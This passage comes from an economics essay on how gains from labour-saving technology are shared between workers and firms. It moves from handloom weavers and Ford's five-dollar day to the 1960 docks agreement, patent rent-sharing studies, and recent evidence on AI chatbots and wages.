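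Crafts has the better case on the labour share. Allen had no annual figures for output prices when he wrote, and his later study, based on tables from the period showing what each social class earned, puts the share at 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846. Profits rose from 17% of income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but mainly at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 22% to 8.5%. Crafts also stresses that the gains were small, since output per worker in 1820 was only 16% higher than in 1770.

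Neither calculation accounts for changes in working hours. Historians have argued that the working year grew longer in this period. If so, some of the extra output came from extra work, and pay per hour rose less than the table suggests.

### The handloom weavers

The national labour share can hold steady while workers in a single trade are ruined. When machines began to spin cotton in the 1770s and 1780s, yarn became cheap and plentiful, and demand for hand weavers soared. A weaver's average weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805, and the number of weavers grew from about 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, counts the gap between their pay and a building labourer's as a rent. Weavers earned less than labourers in 1768, but much more for about twenty years from the late 1790s. Allen argues that this high pay made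 it worthwhile to develop the power loom, since even a clumsy machine could compete with expensive weavers.

Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, collected figures for what happened next.

| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Their weekly pay | 240 pence | 99 pence |
| Cotton factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |
| Their weekly pay | 121 pence | 124 pence |
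| Average weekly pay of both groups | 200 pence | 108 pence |

By 1830 handloom weavers were again earning 75 pence. A parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly income bought about 281 pounds of food around 1800 but only 103 pounds around 1820.

Acemoglu and Johnson mostly blame the power loom for the fall in handloom weavers' pay, but it seems to have been only part of the cause at first. In 1820 Britain had about 14,000 power looms and 240,000 handloom weavers, whose pay had already fallen by more than half. Weaving was easy to learn, and tens of thousands of people had entered the trade while pay was falling. They probably competed away much of the rent before the machines arrived in large numbers. The power loom then destroyed most of what was left of the trade. Machines wove about 5% of cotton cloth around 1815 and 95% by 1845, and only 43,000 handloom weavers remained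 by 1850.

Power looms made weaving less skilled work in Britain, as they did at Lowell, and by the mid-1820s a boy minding two of them could weave up to fifteen times as much as a man working at home. Factory workers received little of this gain. Their pay hardly changed between 1806 and 1820, while output kept growing. Buyers of cloth gained from lower prices, and many mill owners did well, though no complete record of their profits survives. Acemoglu and Johnson note that workers had no legal right to bargain together and that fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832. That must have weakened them, but mill owners could also hire from a large pool of people with few other job options, and wage records alone cannot separate the two causes.

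### Ford's five-dollar day

Low-skilled workers sometimes get a large share of the gains. In 1913 Ford introduced a moving assembly line at its Highland Park factory near Detroit. Each man repeated one or two small operations as the car went past, and the labour needed to assemble a chassis fell from about twelve and a half hours to about an hour and a half. A newcomer could learn most of the jobs in a day or two.

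Ford hired 50,448 men in 1913 to keep an average of 13,623 at work, a turnover rate of 370%. More than 7,300 left in March alone. Only 11% of those men formally quit, while 71% stopped turning up and the company struck them off after five days' absence. On a typical day, Ford had to put 1,300 or 1,400 inexperienced replacements to work.

On 5 January 1914 Ford announced that it would double pay to five dollars a day. It also cut the working day from nine hours to eight. About half of the five dollars was a bonus that depended on workers' character, according to the Adam Smith Institute's *On Henry Ford and his $5 a day*, and Ford sent investigators to workers' homes to check. Women and most men under 22 did not qualify at first.

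People have disagreed about Ford's motive ever since. *Ford's Five-Dollar Day* (2014), an article from The Henry Ford, the museum Ford founded, lists several theories, including philanthropy and a wish to justify speeding up the line. *For higher profits, pay workers more?* (Himes, 2013) stresses lower turnover, which would reduce total labour costs.

Raff and Summers (1986), in *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?*, tested whether Ford's five-dollar day was an efficiency wage, meaning pay set above the going rate to make workers more productive. Men queued for jobs at Ford, which they would have had no special reason to do if the wage had only made up for unpleasant work. Productivity and profits both rose, whereas profits should have fallen if the wage had been a gift. Raff and Summers concluded that the efficiency-wage explanation fits well. But Model T sales were growing fast, so some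 of the extra profit probably had nothing to do with pay.

Lower turnover alone is unlikely to have covered the cost of the raise. Paying 13,623 men an extra $2.50 a day for 300 days costs about $10.2 million. Ending turnover completely would have saved Ford from hiring 50,448 men, so the raise would have paid for itself only if each hire cost the company at least $200 or so, which was 80 days' pay at the old rate. That is a lot for a job people could learn in a day or two. Any further gain had to come from men who worked harder, came in every day and put up with a faster line.

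Raff, in *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford*, later agreed that the men earned more than their outside option but found efficiency-wage theories an implausible explanation. Ford may have raised wages to prevent labor unrest, since a few men who stopped work could halt everyone further along the line. He kept unions out of his factories for many years afterwards.

Under either explanation, the men could share in the gain because an empty place or a stoppage was expensive for Ford, even if a newcomer could learn the job quickly. The assembly line made each man's skill less important but his attendance more important, much like the joint design in Stole and Zwiebel's example. The early cotton mills had less reason to pay more, since they could find people who would stay for the going wage. After Ford's raise, other carmakers and parts suppliers soon raised their own pay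 to keep up, according to The Henry Ford.

### A bargain on the docks

Ford decided by himself what to give his workers, but on the West Coast of the United States a union negotiated the division of the gains before the machines arrived. In October 1960 the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union, led by Harry Bridges, signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement with the Pacific Maritime Association, which represented the shipping and cargo companies.

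The union had long enforced rules that protected jobs. They limited a sling load to 2,100 pounds, set minimum sizes for gangs and made dockers handle some cargo twice. The union gave up most of these rules, as long as the work remained safe, and accepted new machinery. In return the employers paid $29 million over five and a half years, on these terms:

- No fully registered docker would lose his job because of the changes. The workforce would shrink as men retired.
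- If there was too little work, a fund would make up the men's weekly pay to a guaranteed minimum.
- A docker who retired at 65 after 25 years would receive $7,920, the equivalent of $220 a month for three years. Men could also retire early.

The dockers' work rules had given them an economic rent, and the employers in effect bought it from them for a fixed $29 million. The companies kept whatever they saved beyond that. Trade grew so much that the men hardly needed the pay guarantee, and the companies saved far more than they had paid.

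The agreement did nothing for partially registered dockers, known as B men, who took the work left after fully registered men had chosen. It also did nothing for casual workers or for people who might have become dockers later if the workforce had not shrunk. Eric Hoffer, a San Francisco docker and writer, objected that one generation had no right to sell conditions it had inherited from another.

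### How much of a firm's gain reaches its workers

Ford and the docks are famous because they were unusual. To find out what firms normally share with workers, economists look for events that make some firms richer than similar ones. *Who Profits from Patents?* (Kline, Petkova and colleagues, 2019) compares firms whose applications the US patent office allowed at its first decision with firms whose applications it rejected at first, using tax records to track their workers' pay.

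A valuable patent raised both the firm's income and its workers' earnings. Workers received about 30 cents of each extra dollar to be divided between pay and profit. Those who already worked at the firm when it applied for the patent received about twice that share. Pay for new recruits did not change. The gains went mostly to men and to people in the top half of the firm's pay scale, who also became less likely to leave. Kline and colleagues take this as a sign that firms share gains with the people who are hardest to replace.

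Older studies found less sharing. Card and co-authors reviewed them in 2018 and reported that a firm with 10% more output per worker typically pays its workers about 0.5% to 1.5% more. If pay is 60% of the firm's income, workers get only 3 to 9 cents of each extra dollar. Part of the difference may be that firms don't pass some year-to-year changes in output on to workers, while the gains from a patent last longer.

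If firms share gains mainly with workers who are hard to replace, a machine that makes a job easier to learn raises the firm's income while weakening the workers' claim to a share of it. The 30-cent estimate comes from patents, which usually protect new products, and a firm that sells more of a product needs its workers. Workers who lose tasks to a machine would probably get less than 30 cents of each dollar gained.

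### Pay since the arrival of chatbots

Researchers can study who receives the gains from AI chatbots as those gains occur. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 people in 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The respondents worked in eleven occupations that chatbots can help with, such as accounting, teaching and software development. They used Danish records to compare how earnings and hours had changed for people who used chatbots and for similar people who didn't, and found that chatbots had little effect on either.

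Two years after the release of ChatGPT, the data rule out an average effect on pay larger than 2%. Daily users and people who reported large productivity gains did no better. Most people in the occupations studied negotiate their pay every year, so employers had time to adjust it.

Many workers thought they were more productive. In workplaces that encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained people to use them, 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. But 85% of users spent the time they saved on other tasks, and the gain brought them neither shorter days nor higher pay. Employers may have got more work done, customers may have got better service, or the gain may have been smaller than workers believed. Humlum and Vestergaard could not check these possibilities because their data on company finances ended in 2022.

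Chatbot users who changed occupation saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people. They tended to move into better-paid work where chatbots were useful. The most common moves were into IT support and office jobs that require no formal qualification. Newcomers like these are the workers job deskilling can help. But they were too few to raise average earnings, and they might have moved up without AI.

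Comparing chatbot users with non-users in the same occupation can miss an effect on pay. If chatbots made an occupation easier to enter, competition would hold down pay for everyone in it, including those who never used one. Users and non-users would still look alike, so detecting this effect requires comparing occupations with each other.

Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, studied 321 American occupations from 2015 to 2025 for the investment firm Apollo. They measured each occupation's exposure to AI by how much people actually used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for its tasks. After 2023, real pay in the most exposed occupations grew about 6.7 percentage points less than in the others, but they detected no effect on employment. The estimated pay loss was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of workers and 24.3% for service workers, while top earners had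 no measurable loss. Edlich and Slok put the total at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million people, or about $4,800 each, and suggested that firms were capturing the productivity gains from AI by holding down pay.

The sample is too small to support that much. Only 11 of the 321 occupations counted as highly exposed, as 凤凰网科技's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC's reporting, points out, so the estimate for service workers must rest on very few. The figures for single occupations, which IT之家's *新研究：AI对就业市场的真正威胁不是失业，而是让加薪更困难* (2026) lists, are noisy too:

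| Occupation | Exposure to AI (0 to 1) | Change in real pay, 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 0.75 | −6.1% |
| Medical transcriptionists | 0.64 | −1.5% |
| Wholesale sales representatives | 0.63 | −1.3% |
| Statistical assistants | 0.51 | −5.4% |
| Personal financial advisers | more than 0.33 | +8.4% |
| Administrative law judges | about 0.30 | +17.5% |
| Radio announcers and DJs | low | −52% |

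Programmers fit the theory, but technology firms were also cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute, cited by 凤凰网科技, adds that cheaper software could leave other firms with more money to spend on other workers. If those workers' pay rose, pay in exposed occupations would seem to fall by comparison, even if nobody in them earned less. Acemoglu told CNBC that he had seen no convincing evidence yet that AI had significantly affected pay in any industry or group, though he expects it to affect American workers more through lower pay than through lost jobs.

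Edlich and Slok's inference about firms is weaker still, because they measured pay and employment but neither productivity nor profit. They therefore can't show that there was a productivity gain for firms to capture, and slower pay growth could have other causes. *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that, as recently as April 2026, Slok had written that AI was not yet visible in data on employment, productivity or inflation.

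American payroll records also point the other way. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found fewer young people in exposed jobs in these records, but little change in pay up to September 2025. The records track individual workers' pay by month, so they are better evidence than averages for eleven occupations. Both results could be partly right, because hiring fewer beginners raises an occupation's average wage, which would hide some of any fall in pay. Danish records show the same decline in young people's employment in exposed occupations, but firms that had adopted chatbots did not reduce it more than firms that hadn't.

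The labour share of US output fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网科技. This is the lowest figure since the series began in 1947, and it reflects pay growing more slowly than output. But the share was falling long before chatbots existed, so AI can explain only the latest part of the decline, if any.

Some firms do seem to have a gain to divide. Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, found that firms that invested more in AI, measured by how many people with AI skills they employed, have recently had faster productivity growth. They trace it to lasting knowledge that a firm builds up as its staff learn better ways to work. If that knowledge stays in the firm's software and procedures, workers who leave take little of it with them, so threatening to leave should get them a smaller share of the gain. If it depends on the people who built it, they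 are in the same position as Kline and colleagues' senior staff. Finding out which is true would require the same kind of data as the patent study, linking the income of firms that adopt AI to the pay of their individual workers.
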